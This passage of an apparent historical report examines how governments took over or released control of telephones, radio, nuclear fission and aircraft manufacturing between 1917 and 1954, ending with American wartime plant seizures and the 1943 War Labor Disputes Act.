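Burleson's most lasting effect may have been on competition. He ordered companies to push ahead with mergers that the Kingsbury Commitment was meant to slow, and he approved 34 combinations of competing telephone systems. In 1921, much as Burleson had proposed, Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. The Bell System's market share rose from below half in 1907 to 80 percent by 1934.

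Janson and Yoo argue that historians have blamed Vail too much for this monopoly and Burleson too little. They have a point, since Bell bought many more lines in 1918 than in the years just before, then fewer in 1919 and 1920. But their figures also show purchases rising in 1917, before the takeover. Many independents had run out of easy places to expand and wanted to sell or divide up territory, and they lobbied for the 1921 law themselves. Burleson seems to have sped up a change already happening.

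The railroads came out of federal control with a stronger federal regulator, as the ratchet effect would predict, but the telephone companies did not. In 1934 Congress barred the new Federal Communications Commission from setting rates for calls within a state, and Janson and Yoo think that memories of Burleson's rate increases probably contributed. The cause of public ownership also became much weaker. The war may also have improved AT&T's reputation. Communications historians John and Laborie write that the Army Signal Corps' wartime telephone project made private management look public-spirited, which helped discredit government ownership.

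### Radio under the Navy

The Radio Act of 1912 allowed the president to close or take control of radio stations in time of war, so the government didn't need a new law to take over radio. Wilson used this power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations into its own network and closed all the others. Amateurs had to take down their antennas, seal their equipment and certify that they had done both. At the time, people used radio mostly to send messages to ships and across oceans, and regular broadcasting had not begun.

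The Navy had wanted control before the war, just as Burleson had. A bill to give it the whole radio system had hearings in January 1917 but died in committee. Once in charge, the Navy solved a patent problem that had held the industry back. Different companies owned patents on different parts of the vacuum tube, so nobody could make a good one without infringing somebody else's patent. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised to protect manufacturers from patent claims, and in 1918 Congress required patent owners to sue the government, not the manufacturer, over work done for the government.

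Ten days after the armistice, the chairman of the House committee responsible for radio introduced a bill to make the Navy's control permanent. Wilson and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels supported it, but the Navy had alienated both the large companies and the amateurs, and the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department all wanted radio for themselves. The committee was angriest about the Navy's wartime purchases of radio companies. It shelved the bill, Congress banned further purchases, and one member called for Daniels's impeachment. A second attempt in July 1919 met the same opposition, and the stations returned to private hands in 1920.

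The Navy did not want to return the radio stations it had taken over to American Marconi, the previous leader of the industry, because it believed that British interests controlled the company. It approached General Electric about founding a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Only US citizens could be officers or directors, and foreigners could own no more than 20 percent of the stock. American Marconi transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. RCA then exchanged patent rights with General Electric and AT&T. This resolved the patent conflicts without the Navy and gave RCA something close to a government-approved monopoly.

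### Why neither department kept control

The Post Office and the Navy both held their industries under wartime powers. They needed a new law to keep control, and Congress had already rejected permanent control of both industries before the armistice. In 1918 lawmakers gave Wilson control of the telephone and telegraph systems because he said the war required it. Once the fighting stopped, Burleson and Daniels had to win the long-running debate over public ownership without that justification, and defend how they had run the industries.

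Telephone customers saw the results of Burleson's management on their bills, and his rate increases turned the state commissions against him. The Navy had few paying customers, and it lost its bid to control radio mainly because it had made enemies of the people who knew radio best and had spent money on companies in a way that Congress resented. It also faced rivals inside the administration, whereas Burleson had the support of the war and navy secretaries when he asked for control of the telephone and telegraph lines.

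Both departments still got part of what they wanted. Telephone service moved toward the single system that Burleson had argued for, though under AT&T, and the leading radio company was now American. Private owners had most of the control and profits in both industries, but officials had helped shape the industries they returned.

Wilson's power over telephone and telegraph lines covered only one war, but the president's wartime power over radio remained law and was included in the Communications Act of 1934. *Powers of President*, a later report by the U.S. Congress, proposed giving the president substantially the same power over the lines as over radio, in time of war or threatened war.

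## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1954

After the First World War, Congress refused to let the Post Office keep the telephones or the Navy keep radio. After the Second World War, however, it kept nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms to release energy, under government control. In August 1946, almost a year after Japan's surrender, Congress gave a new federal commission a monopoly on the materials, the production plants and the weapons. It let private companies into part of the field in 1954 and opened more of it in 1964, but the government has kept its monopoly on the weapons.

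Unlike railroads or telephones, fission had no industry for the government to take over in 1939. Researchers at a few university laboratories had what knowledge there was, and the government paid for nearly everything that came later.

### Two slow years

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, discovered just before Christmas 1938 that uranium atoms break in two when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists soon saw that this chain reaction might proceed steadily and generate power, or accelerate and explode.

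Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. According to Alex Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, he filed a British patent on chain reactions in 1934, before he knew which element would work, and the patent stayed secret until 1949. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in America, Britain and France to keep their fission results out of the journals so that German scientists couldn't use them. A team in Paris published anyway. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably helped bring about the censorship that followed.

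Officials were slow to act. In March 1939 a Columbia University dean arranged for Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the chain-reaction experiments there, to meet the Navy. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, the Navy only expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, and an economist friend of the president delivered the letter on October 11, six weeks after war broke out in Europe.

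Roosevelt responded by appointing the Uranium Committee, a small group of civilian and military officials under the director of the National Bureau of Standards. *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's history (Gosling 2010), dates the government's first spending on fission to February 1940, when it gave $6,000 for graphite and uranium. Szilard later recalled that he had wanted only official recognition, to help him raise private money. He put pressure on the committee by sending a journal a paper on how to build a chain reaction. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would be published unless somebody stopped it.

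The committee had good reason to doubt that a bomb was possible. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. The rarer uranium-235 can, but a reaction that depends on slow neutrons would blow the metal apart before releasing much energy. A bomb would need fast neutrons and fairly pure uranium-235, and nobody had enough of it to test this. Because the two forms are chemically identical, they can be separated only by their tiny difference in weight. One machine of the best type available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235. Private foundations paid for most of the American research in 1939 and 1940.

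### What changed in 1941

In June 1940 Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under a new defense research body led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush blocked further publication on uranium, much as Szilard had wanted, but he hesitated to spend heavily. In May 1941 a review by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that a bomb was possible at some indefinite date, but certainly not before 1945. A second review in July promised no immediate applications. Bush's deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, had argued that the project should "be put in wraps for the duration of the war", as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014).

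A few days after the second review, Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out that a bomb needed far less uranium-235 than people had assumed. The committee estimated that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon and that it could be ready in about two years. The estimate was too optimistic, but it persuaded the Americans because it gave them a specific weapon and a date that fell within the war. Mark Oliphant, whom the British sent over that summer to find out why so little was happening, won over several leading American physicists, and by September Conant had changed his mind.

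The government then committed itself in steps:

- On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost, but not to start production.
- On January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, he returned Bush's next report with a handwritten OK.
- In the summer of 1942 the Army took over construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. In September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge.
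- On December 28, 1942, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants.

On December 2, in Chicago, Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, one day after Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction.

The American project was a response to the war in Europe, and Roosevelt asked for the crucial study two months before the United States declared war. He had approved Bush's first committee as France was about to fall, and had created a stronger research agency six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. But being at war was not enough to bring about a major effort. In early 1942 the German army judged a bomb feasible but decided against a major effort, partly because it expected to win soon. Wellerstein thinks the United States could easily have decided the same way without the British. He also points out that Roosevelt approved the program on Bush's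 advice, apparently without consulting anybody else.

### What the state built and what it took

By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. More than 125,000 people worked directly on the project at its peak, and about 500,000 worked on it at some point, almost 1 percent of the civilian labor force. According to Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, 63 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where enormous plants separated uranium-235. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, a second bomb material that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

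Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, DuPont built and ran Hanford, and Union Carbide ran one of the main plants at Oak Ridge. DuPont had told Groves that mass production of plutonium was possible by 1945 under the best circumstances, but unlikely. Groves appealed to its managers' patriotism, and they took the job for costs plus a one-dollar fee. DuPont remained a private company and kept control of its other businesses, such as nylon and paint, while the government owned what it built and produced at Hanford.

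The Manhattan Project took some private property. The Army bought or condemned hundreds of thousands of acres in Tennessee and Washington State and moved the residents out. It also took control of rights to inventions, which in 1942 were the closest thing to private ownership of the technology.

Bush's agency wrote contracts that let the government decide who got the rights to any invention made on the project. According to Turchetti's *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (2006), the big industrial contractors accepted these terms. At Los Alamos a patent office told scientists to keep workbooks that would stand up in court, and people leaving had to declare that they had no unrecorded inventions. Fermi assigned the government eighteen patents for the symbolic price of one dollar. By January 1947 the patent staff had logged more than 5,600 inventions and secretly filed some 2,100 patent applications.

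Wellerstein argues in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that the government's patents were an improvised attempt at legal control of the bomb. They also kept scientists and contractors from using ownership to influence policy. Szilard tried to use his rights in the reactor to gain more say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave, and he signed.

Inventions made before the federal contracts were harder to deal with. Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had patented the use of slow neutrons, on which every reactor of the time depended. After Italy and the United States went to war, Fermi's lawyer warned him to report the patent to the Alien Property Custodian, the office that took over enemy-owned property, or risk losing it. The government used the invention throughout the war and paid the group $300,000 for it in 1953, far less than the two sides had first agreed.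 The Berkeley chemists who had discovered plutonium before they had a federal contract got $100,000 each in 1955. The Constitution required the government to compensate both groups, but they had to bargain with it as the only lawful buyer.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Wartime contracts and secrecy orders could not preserve the government's monopoly on fission in peacetime, so Congress needed a new law. In October 1945, the War Department's allies introduced the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists opposed because they thought it gave the military too large a role. The House passed a rival version, sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, by 265 votes to 79, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, and President Truman signed the final text on August 1, 1946. The main dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians would control the monopoly, and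 few people in Washington proposed leaving fission to private companies.

Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five civilian commissioners, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of everything Groves had built. They took over in January 1947. The main provisions were:

- **Plants.** Only the commission could own facilities that produced fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. Research facilities were exempt if they were too small to make a bomb's worth within a reasonable time. The commission could still hire companies to run its plants.
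- **Materials.** All fissionable material in the country became the commission's property at once, with compensation for any owners. The commission could lend it to researchers, doctors and licensees, but never enough to build a bomb. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, though nobody could transfer it after mining without a license.
- **Weapons.** Nobody could make or possess an atomic weapon without the commission's authority, and the commission itself needed the president's consent, at least once a year, to produce them.
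- **Civilian use.** A company needed a license to use atomic energy. Before the commission could issue licenses for a new use, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then Congress had 90 days in session to react.
- **Patents.** The Act ended patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and it revoked existing ones with compensation. Where a patent was essential to civilian use, the commission could make the owner license it for a reasonable royalty.

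Anyone who thought the compensation too low could take half of the offer and sue for the rest.

Congress also created an unusual category of secret called "restricted data." It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, except what the commission had cleared for publication. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even someone working at home who has never seen a government file. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows the government to apply this rule to private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked, but it dropped the case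 after a newspaper printed similar material.

The rule also cut off the British and Canadian governments, which had contributed scientists and technology to the project. Britain, whose report had persuaded Roosevelt, had to build its own bomb.

In 1946, in peacetime, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission far more control than Burleson had asked for in 1918. Burleson had wanted to keep the telephone and telegraph networks, which private companies had built and would lobby to get back, and his rate increases had angered millions of customers. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic plants, which had no civilian customers, and the only former owners to satisfy were a few patent holders. The bombing of Hiroshima had also strengthened the case for control more than any official could have. The law followed the war and the bombs, but it wasn't an emergency power, and Congress set no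 date for it to end.

### What Congress released, and what it kept

In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched his "Atoms for Peace" campaign, which proposed an international bank of nuclear material for peaceful use. The following August he signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The act let private companies build, own and operate reactors under license and patent civilian inventions. The Atomic Energy Commission declassified more information and released many of the patents it had held in secret. It still owned all the fuel, and companies had to lease it.

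In August 1964 the U.S. Congress amended the law again to let companies own nuclear fuel. But the government ran all of the country's uranium enrichment plants into the 1990s, so utilities that bought uranium still had to send it to federal plants.

Congress kept the government's monopoly on nuclear weapons. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, it made no substantial change to the rules on manufacture and custody. Most of the stockpile later moved from the commission to the armed forces, but it stayed within the government. Private contractors continued to run weapons plants for the government, as DuPont had done.

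Congress seems to have released civilian nuclear power in 1954 because the government monopoly had become less useful. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the monopoly no longer protected a technology that only the United States had. Both countries were also building power reactors, and American officials wanted to sell American ones abroad. The railroads had gone back to their owners once an emergency was over, but in 1954 the Cold War was at its height.

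The government could safely let companies own power reactors while keeping the enrichment plants, because reactors and bombs need different materials. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while the Oak Ridge plants enriched uranium to an average of 84 percent for the first uranium bomb. A company that owns a power reactor therefore does not own bomb material, and it can't easily make any, since enrichment on that scale required some of the largest and most expensive factories in the world.

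Civilian nuclear power is not fully separate from weapons, because every uranium reactor also makes some plutonium. Using it in a bomb requires extracting it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel, which is difficult to hide but well within a government's abilities. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Governments have had to use licensing and inspection to maintain the control that state ownership once provided.

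### Did the monopoly hold back nuclear power?

Critics say that eight years of state monopoly delayed civilian nuclear power. An op-ed against nationalizing AI, which OODA Loop summarized, blames the Atomic Energy Commission for putting weapons ahead of electricity, which it says could otherwise have become almost free.

Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to put defense first, and scarce uranium and the people who understood it went first to weapons work. Secrecy also made it difficult for an outside company to judge whether a reactor would be profitable, and a company that developed one couldn't have owned the fuel or the plutonium it produced. No private firm could experiment on its own account during this period, so nobody knows what one would have achieved.

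But private companies were slow to invest after the law changed, because coal was cheap and utilities worried about the cost of an accident. Congress had to limit their liability in 1957 and promise that the government would cover damages beyond what private insurers would pay. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened that December at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a reactor that the commission owned. Utilities didn't order large numbers of reactors until the mid-1960s. Nuclear electricity is still nowhere near free after decades of private ownership, and construction costs for American plants rose steeply after the first wave.

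The government also gave the industry its start, because the Navy wanted reactors for submarines and the water-cooled design it paid for became the basis of most commercial reactors. Some people fault the state for this too, since a design chosen for submarines may not have been the best for power stations. Without the government monopoly, civilian power would probably have arrived a few years earlier, but cheap coal and the cost of building the plants would have slowed it anyway.

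## Aircraft makers and the jet engine, 1917 to 1945

Aircraft manufacturing, unlike fission, began in private hands. Governments soon became its main customers, which gave officials a choice they had not had with the railroads or telephones. They could take over an aircraft maker or get much of what they wanted through orders, loans and new factories. Between 1917 and 1945 the United States, Germany, France and Britain used both methods.

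### The American patent pool of 1917

As the United States approached the First World War, two companies held the most important airplane patents. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on keeping an airplane balanced in flight, which the courts had interpreted very broadly. Curtiss, its main rival, owned many others. Wright-Martin asked other manufacturers for 5 percent of the price of each airplane. In March 1917, a month before the declaration of war, Congress gave the Army and Navy $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents, if necessary by condemnation, a compulsory purchase at a price that a court can review.

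The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body, then suggested that the manufacturers pool their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history on a website about the Wright brothers, NACA offered a royalty of 1.25 percent, and the manufacturers resisted. But NACA could promise large orders to companies that cooperated and threaten the others with condemnation. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* recounts that the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, began on July 24 and soon had nearly 200 patents.

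Members paid a flat fee for each airplane they built and could use every patent in the pool. The fee was the same however many patents they used, so nobody had to go to court over who had copied what. It was $200 at first, of which Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss received $40, and the association kept $25 for expenses. On a $10,000 airplane, Wright-Martin's original demand would have come to $500 and NACA's offer to $125. The payments to each company were to stop when they reached $2 million. Critics called the pool an "air trust", and the association halved the fee in 1918.

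Historians disagree about whether patents were holding up production. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that they were not and that government officials created the story. *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015), a post on Patent Progress, an advocacy site that favors patent reform, disputes one of their main contentions. Some of the evidence supports Katznelson and Howells. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, manufacturers repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders, and the military was already paying an 18 percent patent fee on machine guns. The government was buying most of the airplanes and would have paid most of the royalties, so it had an interest in a lower rate. The patent dispute seems to have been at least as much about price as about access.

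The companies kept their factories and patents, but they could no longer refuse a license or set its price. The government had gained control of licensing without taking over the industry. The pool continued after the war until 1975, when the Justice Department ended it on antitrust grounds.

### Junkers and the French law of 1936

Hugo Junkers, a German engineer and professor, pioneered all-metal airplanes. According to Afterburner's *Hugo Junkers*, three days after Hitler came to power in 1933, the new government ordered him to hand over his remaining patents and both his companies, which made aircraft and engines. When he refused, officials accused him of espionage and put him under house arrest. In December he signed over the patents and 51 percent of the shares. The Local's *The German who built planes out of metal* (2015) reports that the government also barred him from Dessau, where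 he had built the business. He died in February 1935, and his widow sold the remaining shares to the state.

The patents were valuable to a government that wanted many companies to build metal warplanes. According to *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, by the UN intellectual property agency WIPO, Junkers had defended them in court against other German designers, including Claude Dornier and Willy Messerschmitt. The government also wanted to produce far more aircraft. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that before 1933 the Dessau factory could build only 18 Ju 52 transports a year, and that the industry's workforce had grown fiftyfold by October 1938, to about 204,000.

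But Junkers was also short of money, and he had been negotiating for government aid before Hitler took power. Time's *Frozen Junkers* put his aircraft company's liabilities at $3.1 million against assets of $5.2 million, most of which it couldn't quickly turn into cash. Afterburner reports that in 1925 a factory he had set up in Russia on official advice failed, and he had to sell the state 66 percent of the company's shares. He later regained control. The Nazis acquired the company by threatening him with prison, but a democratic government had already done so in peacetime by rescuing it.

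The Popular Front, an alliance of left-wing parties, won France's election in spring 1936 with a program that included nationalizing the arms industry. A law of August 11 let the government expropriate arms plants in return for compensation. Air Minister Pierre Cot used it to combine most of the airframe factories into regional companies in which the state held a majority, while the main engine makers stayed private. He hired some of the former owners as managers, including Marcel Bloch, who ran the company that absorbed his own factories. According to aeroVFR's *Retour sur les nationalisations des constructeurs aéronautiques en 1936* (2020), the original plan left out Toulouse, and local politicians, most of whom supported the government, demanded a nationalized plant. They got one, under the designer Émile Dewoitine.

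After nationalization, Dewoitine's Toulouse company built a good fighter, the D.520, although Lord Brabazon, a former British aircraft minister, later claimed that the French industry never built a worthwhile airplane after that point. French output also rose from a few dozen airplanes a month in 1938 to several hundred by the spring of 1940. The increase came late, and much of it resulted from the money that France began to spend in 1938, so the figures are little evidence for or against nationalization.

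Neither country was at war, so these takeovers support the claim that states act in emergencies only if rearmament counts as an emergency. Germany was formally in an emergency, since a decree of February 1933 had suspended constitutional rights, including the protection of property. But the government had issued the decree after a fire in the parliament building, which had nothing to do with aircraft, and the war it was preparing for was one it was planning. If a state's own war preparations count as an emergency, any takeover of an arms maker fits the claim.

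The case for an emergency is stronger in France. Germany had sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, and the danger was obvious. The French Sénat's archives list a hearing that July at which Cot compared the two countries' air forces. But the government was also carrying out an election promise, and the French left had wanted to end private arms profits for years. On balance, both cases count against the strict claim that takeovers happen only in an emergency, but they fit the looser claim that takeovers become more likely when a government expects a war.

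### Short Brothers, 1943

By 1943 Britain had about 1.7 million people making aircraft, compared with about 35,000 production workers in 1935, according to Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*. Short Brothers, one of the oldest companies in the industry, made Sunderland flying boats and Stirling bombers. The Royal Air Force was satisfied with the designs, but the company struggled to build them in quantity. Lord Geddes said in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Short Brothers*) that it had at one time needed about 120,000 hours of labor per airplane, when another company needed 40,000 for a comparable one. He thought its people were artists who couldn't adapt to mass production. The government had put nearly three times Short Brothers' own capital into the company.

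The Ministry of Aircraft Production tried weaker measures first:

1. Two investigators reported that the company couldn't carry the load expected of it, and they blamed its senior management.
2. The ministry proposed a new chairman. The board rejected him, chose Sir Frederick Heaton instead, and then overruled Heaton's proposals.
3. The ministry appointed a controller to run the company.
4. In March 1943 the minister, Sir Stafford Cripps, took all the shares under Defence Regulation 78, a wartime rule that allowed him to transfer them to people he named.

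Members of Parliament asked Cripps why he hadn't rented Short Brothers, as the government had done with the railways. He replied, in Hansard (1943), that he could requisition physical assets but not the business itself. Ministers also argued that the shareholders appointed the directors, so a controller could do little against a hostile board. But Cripps put a controller into another company, General Aircraft, without taking its shares. He evidently took the shares of Short Brothers mainly because its board had resisted.

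The Treasury paid 29 shillings and 3 pence (about £1.46) for each ordinary share, the market price on March 17 (Hansard, 1943). Owners who thought this too low could go to an independent arbitrator. Conservative members worried less about the price than about the regulation's lack of any provision for returning the shares. Churchill promised a "fair, free review under normal political conditions" after the war (Hansard, 1943).

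The shareholders never got the company back. The government concentrated its operations in Belfast, and in 1947 the company became part of Short Brothers and Harland. The government owned most of the business until selling it to the Canadian company Bombardier in 1989. A temporary power had led to 46 years of state ownership, longer than the takeovers of American railroads and telephones combined. British ministers could keep the company because Regulation 78 transferred the shares outright, whereas the law set an end date for federal control in the United States.

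In May 1944 a member of Parliament pointed to the company's higher output and asked Cripps to take over the rest of the aircraft industry. Although Cripps was a socialist, he answered only "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1944). Britain nationalized only three companies during the war, according to *The Thin Edge of the Wedge?* (Millward and Singleton, 2010). The other two were Power Jets and the instrument maker S.G. Brown. Cripps said in 1945 that his ministry had about 15,000 firms to control and plan.

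### Frank Whittle and Power Jets, 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. He and two former pilots, Rolf Williams and J.C.B. Tinling, set up Power Jets in 1936 with a few thousand pounds from investors, and their first engine ran in April 1937. The Air Ministry gave little help until June 1939, when its director of research saw the engine running well. From July the state paid all of the company's expenses, which came to about £1.3 million by the end of 1943, including a new factory at Whetstone. The state gave the manufacturing contracts to larger companies, and first Rover and then Rolls-Royce developed Whittle's engine for production.

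In April 1943 Whittle wrote to Cripps proposing that the state nationalize the whole jet engine industry. He argued that only the shareholders of Power Jets had risked their own money, while other companies were receiving his ideas along with government contracts. He added that after the war nobody would be able to work out who owned which part of the engine. Whittle later believed that his letter had set off the takeover of Power Jets. Nahum doubts that it was decisive, because officials were already unhappy about paying for a private company they couldn't control, and Cripps wanted a national research center for jet engines. In October Cripps told Whittle that he would nationalize only Power Jets.

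Power Jets had almost no bargaining power. Cripps told Parliament that he could take back the Whetstone factory, which the state owned, and leave the company idle until the end of the war (Hansard, 1944). In private he also threatened to transfer the workers and leave the company with only its patents. According to the timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé*, the ministry refused arbitration and the directors reluctantly accepted its offer in January 1944. The final price was about £135,500. Williams and Tinling each received about £46,800, and the other investors got back a little over three times what they had put in. Whittle gave his own shares to the state. He received £10,000 in 1944, and a royal commission raised his award to £100,000 in 1948.

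Whether the price was fair depends on how much of the engine's value came from the state's money. The company would have failed in 1939 without that money, and this was the government's main argument. But shareholders had waited almost eight years, and they learned of the takeover just as newspapers were announcing that the jet airplane worked. The Treasury was the only possible buyer and also owned the factory, so the price was not set by anything like a normal sale.

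The state bought Power Jets, the pioneer of the jet engine, and Cripps merged it with the government's own turbine researchers, which annoyed both groups. Its private competitors, the aircraft engine manufacturers, kept the production work and were entitled to the new company's research. After the war the Labour government decided that the company should not build engines at all. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and 16 of the company's leading engineers soon followed. In April John Wilmot, the Minister of Supply, told Parliament that the organization would become the National Gas Turbine Establishment and do only research (Hansard 1946). The company ceased to function in 1948.

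### Government factories in the United States

Most British aircraft makers kept their independence, but the state paid for nearly all of their wartime growth. By June 1943 it had committed £350 million to buildings and machinery. Many companies rented their plants after the war instead of buying them, and the state still owned five of the British Aircraft Corporation's seven factories in 1965.

The United States used the same method on a larger scale. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build at least 50,000 airplanes a year, when the industry was building little more than 2,000. Manufacturers didn't want to pay for factories that might stand empty after the war, as many had after 1918. In August the government created the Defense Plant Corporation, which built and equipped plants, kept ownership of them and leased them to private companies such as Douglas and Bell,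 according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. If a plant made only war goods, the rent was often a dollar a year. The lease usually gave the company an option to buy the plant later.

John Snyder, who helped run the corporation, recalled that it had advanced more than $11 billion in three or four years and built 15 or 20 aircraft plants and all the synthetic rubber plants, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Private money paid for only 22 percent of the aircraft industry's new plant and equipment during the Second World War and the Korean War combined, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry. In effect, the government financed the rest.

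The government decided which airplanes it wanted and how many, as any dominant buyer would, but it did not take over the aircraft companies, which kept their own designs, managers and shareholders. Apart from seizures such as that of North American Aviation during a strike in 1941, the Army left the factories under their usual management. The sale of the plants after the war was not a release in the usual sense, because the government had built them.

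The government took years to sell its wartime plants. By September 1947 it had put up for disposal industrial property valued at about $4.6 billion, most of it from the Defense Plant Corporation, and had sold $1.6 billion of it. It kept the right to take back about $350 million of the property it sold. When the Korean War began, the government had already sold some of the plants it needed and had to pay for new ones.

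### When states bought and when they took over

Public money alone did not lead to a takeover. The British government owned the Power Jets factory at Whetstone, and the American government likewise owned the factories where Douglas and Bell built its airplanes. But American officials had no reason to take over companies that were delivering what the government ordered, and they couldn't easily replace those companies' designers and production managers. Power Jets, by contrast, made prototypes, and Rolls-Royce could already manufacture the engine without it.

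In Germany and at Short Brothers, the state moved against owners or directors who obstructed it. Junkers refused to give up his patents, and the Short board overruled the chairman it had appointed. Ernst Heinkel, a more cooperative German manufacturer, grew rich on state orders, although the government forced him to give up control of his company during the war. The French law, however, covered willing and unwilling owners alike. It was mostly a political decision, and ministers wanted public ownership for its own sake.

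War gave governments more power to take over aircraft makers, but it also made them more dependent on the companies' managers. British officials cited this dependence to defend their restraint. Lord Sherwood, who spoke for the government on Short Brothers, agreed with Brabazon that aircraft production needed freedom and might not benefit from nationalization. In wartime, a badly run takeover could have delayed airplanes the country needed within months, so buying from the existing owners was usually safer.

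## American plant seizures and the courts, 1941 to 1952

On June 9, 1941, President Roosevelt sent about 2,500 soldiers to take over a North American Aviation factory in Los Angeles, where a strike had stopped production. The United States did not enter the Second World War until December, but Roosevelt had declared a national emergency in May. He and his successor, Harry Truman, later seized dozens of plants, mines and transport lines, mostly because of strikes. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't take the country's steel mills without permission from Congress.

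### North American Aviation

The factory made the Mustang fighter, the B-25 bomber and a training plane. *North American Aviation Strike* (L.A. Daily Mirror, 2011) places it at Mines Field in Los Angeles, though most accounts put it in neighboring Inglewood. The workers struck for higher pay on June 5, while federal mediators were still trying to settle the dispute. Communists had influence in the local union, and the Soviet Union still had a pact with Germany, so officials suspected the strike leaders of trying to disrupt American aid to Britain.

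National union leaders opposed the strike too. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025) reports that Richard Frankensteen, who ran the union's aircraft division, denounced the Communist Party in a national broadcast. When he tried to speak to the strikers the next day, they shouted him down. Roosevelt then signed the seizure order, with the approval of Sidney Hillman, a union leader who helped run the defense program.

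Roosevelt (1941) cited the unlimited national emergency he had proclaimed on May 27 and directed the War Department to seize and operate the plant in *Executive Order 8773*. The strike collapsed almost at once. The commanding officer telegraphed, "Employees streaming in," according to *Army Takes Over Plant*, a news report from that week.

Jack Wilson's *Army Keeps Its Bayonets Poised at North American* (1941), an article for a socialist newspaper, reported that over 3,000 soldiers were at the plant and that a colonel had full control of hiring and firing. Wilson was hostile to the seizure. The company's own managers still ran production. A later unsigned account, *FDR forced to send in military during 1941 North American Aviation strike*, reports that output was back to normal by June 12. On July 1 the workers approved a contract with the raises they had demanded, and the soldiers left soon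 afterwards.

For about three weeks, the government decided who could work at the North American Aviation factory and whether they could picket. The company went on building the same airplanes for the same main customer, so the seizure barely counts as a takeover if the test is who made the main decisions.

### The laws of 1940 and 1943

Congress had given the president the power to seize plants in September 1940, in Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the law that introduced the draft. The president could send a priority order to any company able to make what the armed forces needed. If the company refused, or wouldn't sell at a price the government considered reasonable, the president could take immediate possession of its plant. The government had to pay fair compensation, and the company's managers risked prison.

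North American Aviation hadn't refused an order, so Section 9 didn't clearly apply. Attorney General Robert Jackson defended the seizure by arguing that the president had a constitutional duty to keep defense production going. According to *Army Takes Over Plant*, he also said the situation resembled an insurrection more than a strike.

Congress dealt with strikes in June 1943, when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. Many members were angry about a series of coal strikes that spring. The act let the president seize any plant, mine or facility that produced things the war required if a labor dispute had interrupted its work. It also set limits:

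- The president had to find that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort.
- The government had to return the property within 60 days of the plant regaining its earlier productive efficiency.
- Existing terms of employment stayed in force unless the wartime labor board approved a change.
- Anyone who encouraged a strike at a seized plant committed a crime.
- The power to seize would lapse six months after the end of hostilities, which Truman proclaimed on December 31, 1946.

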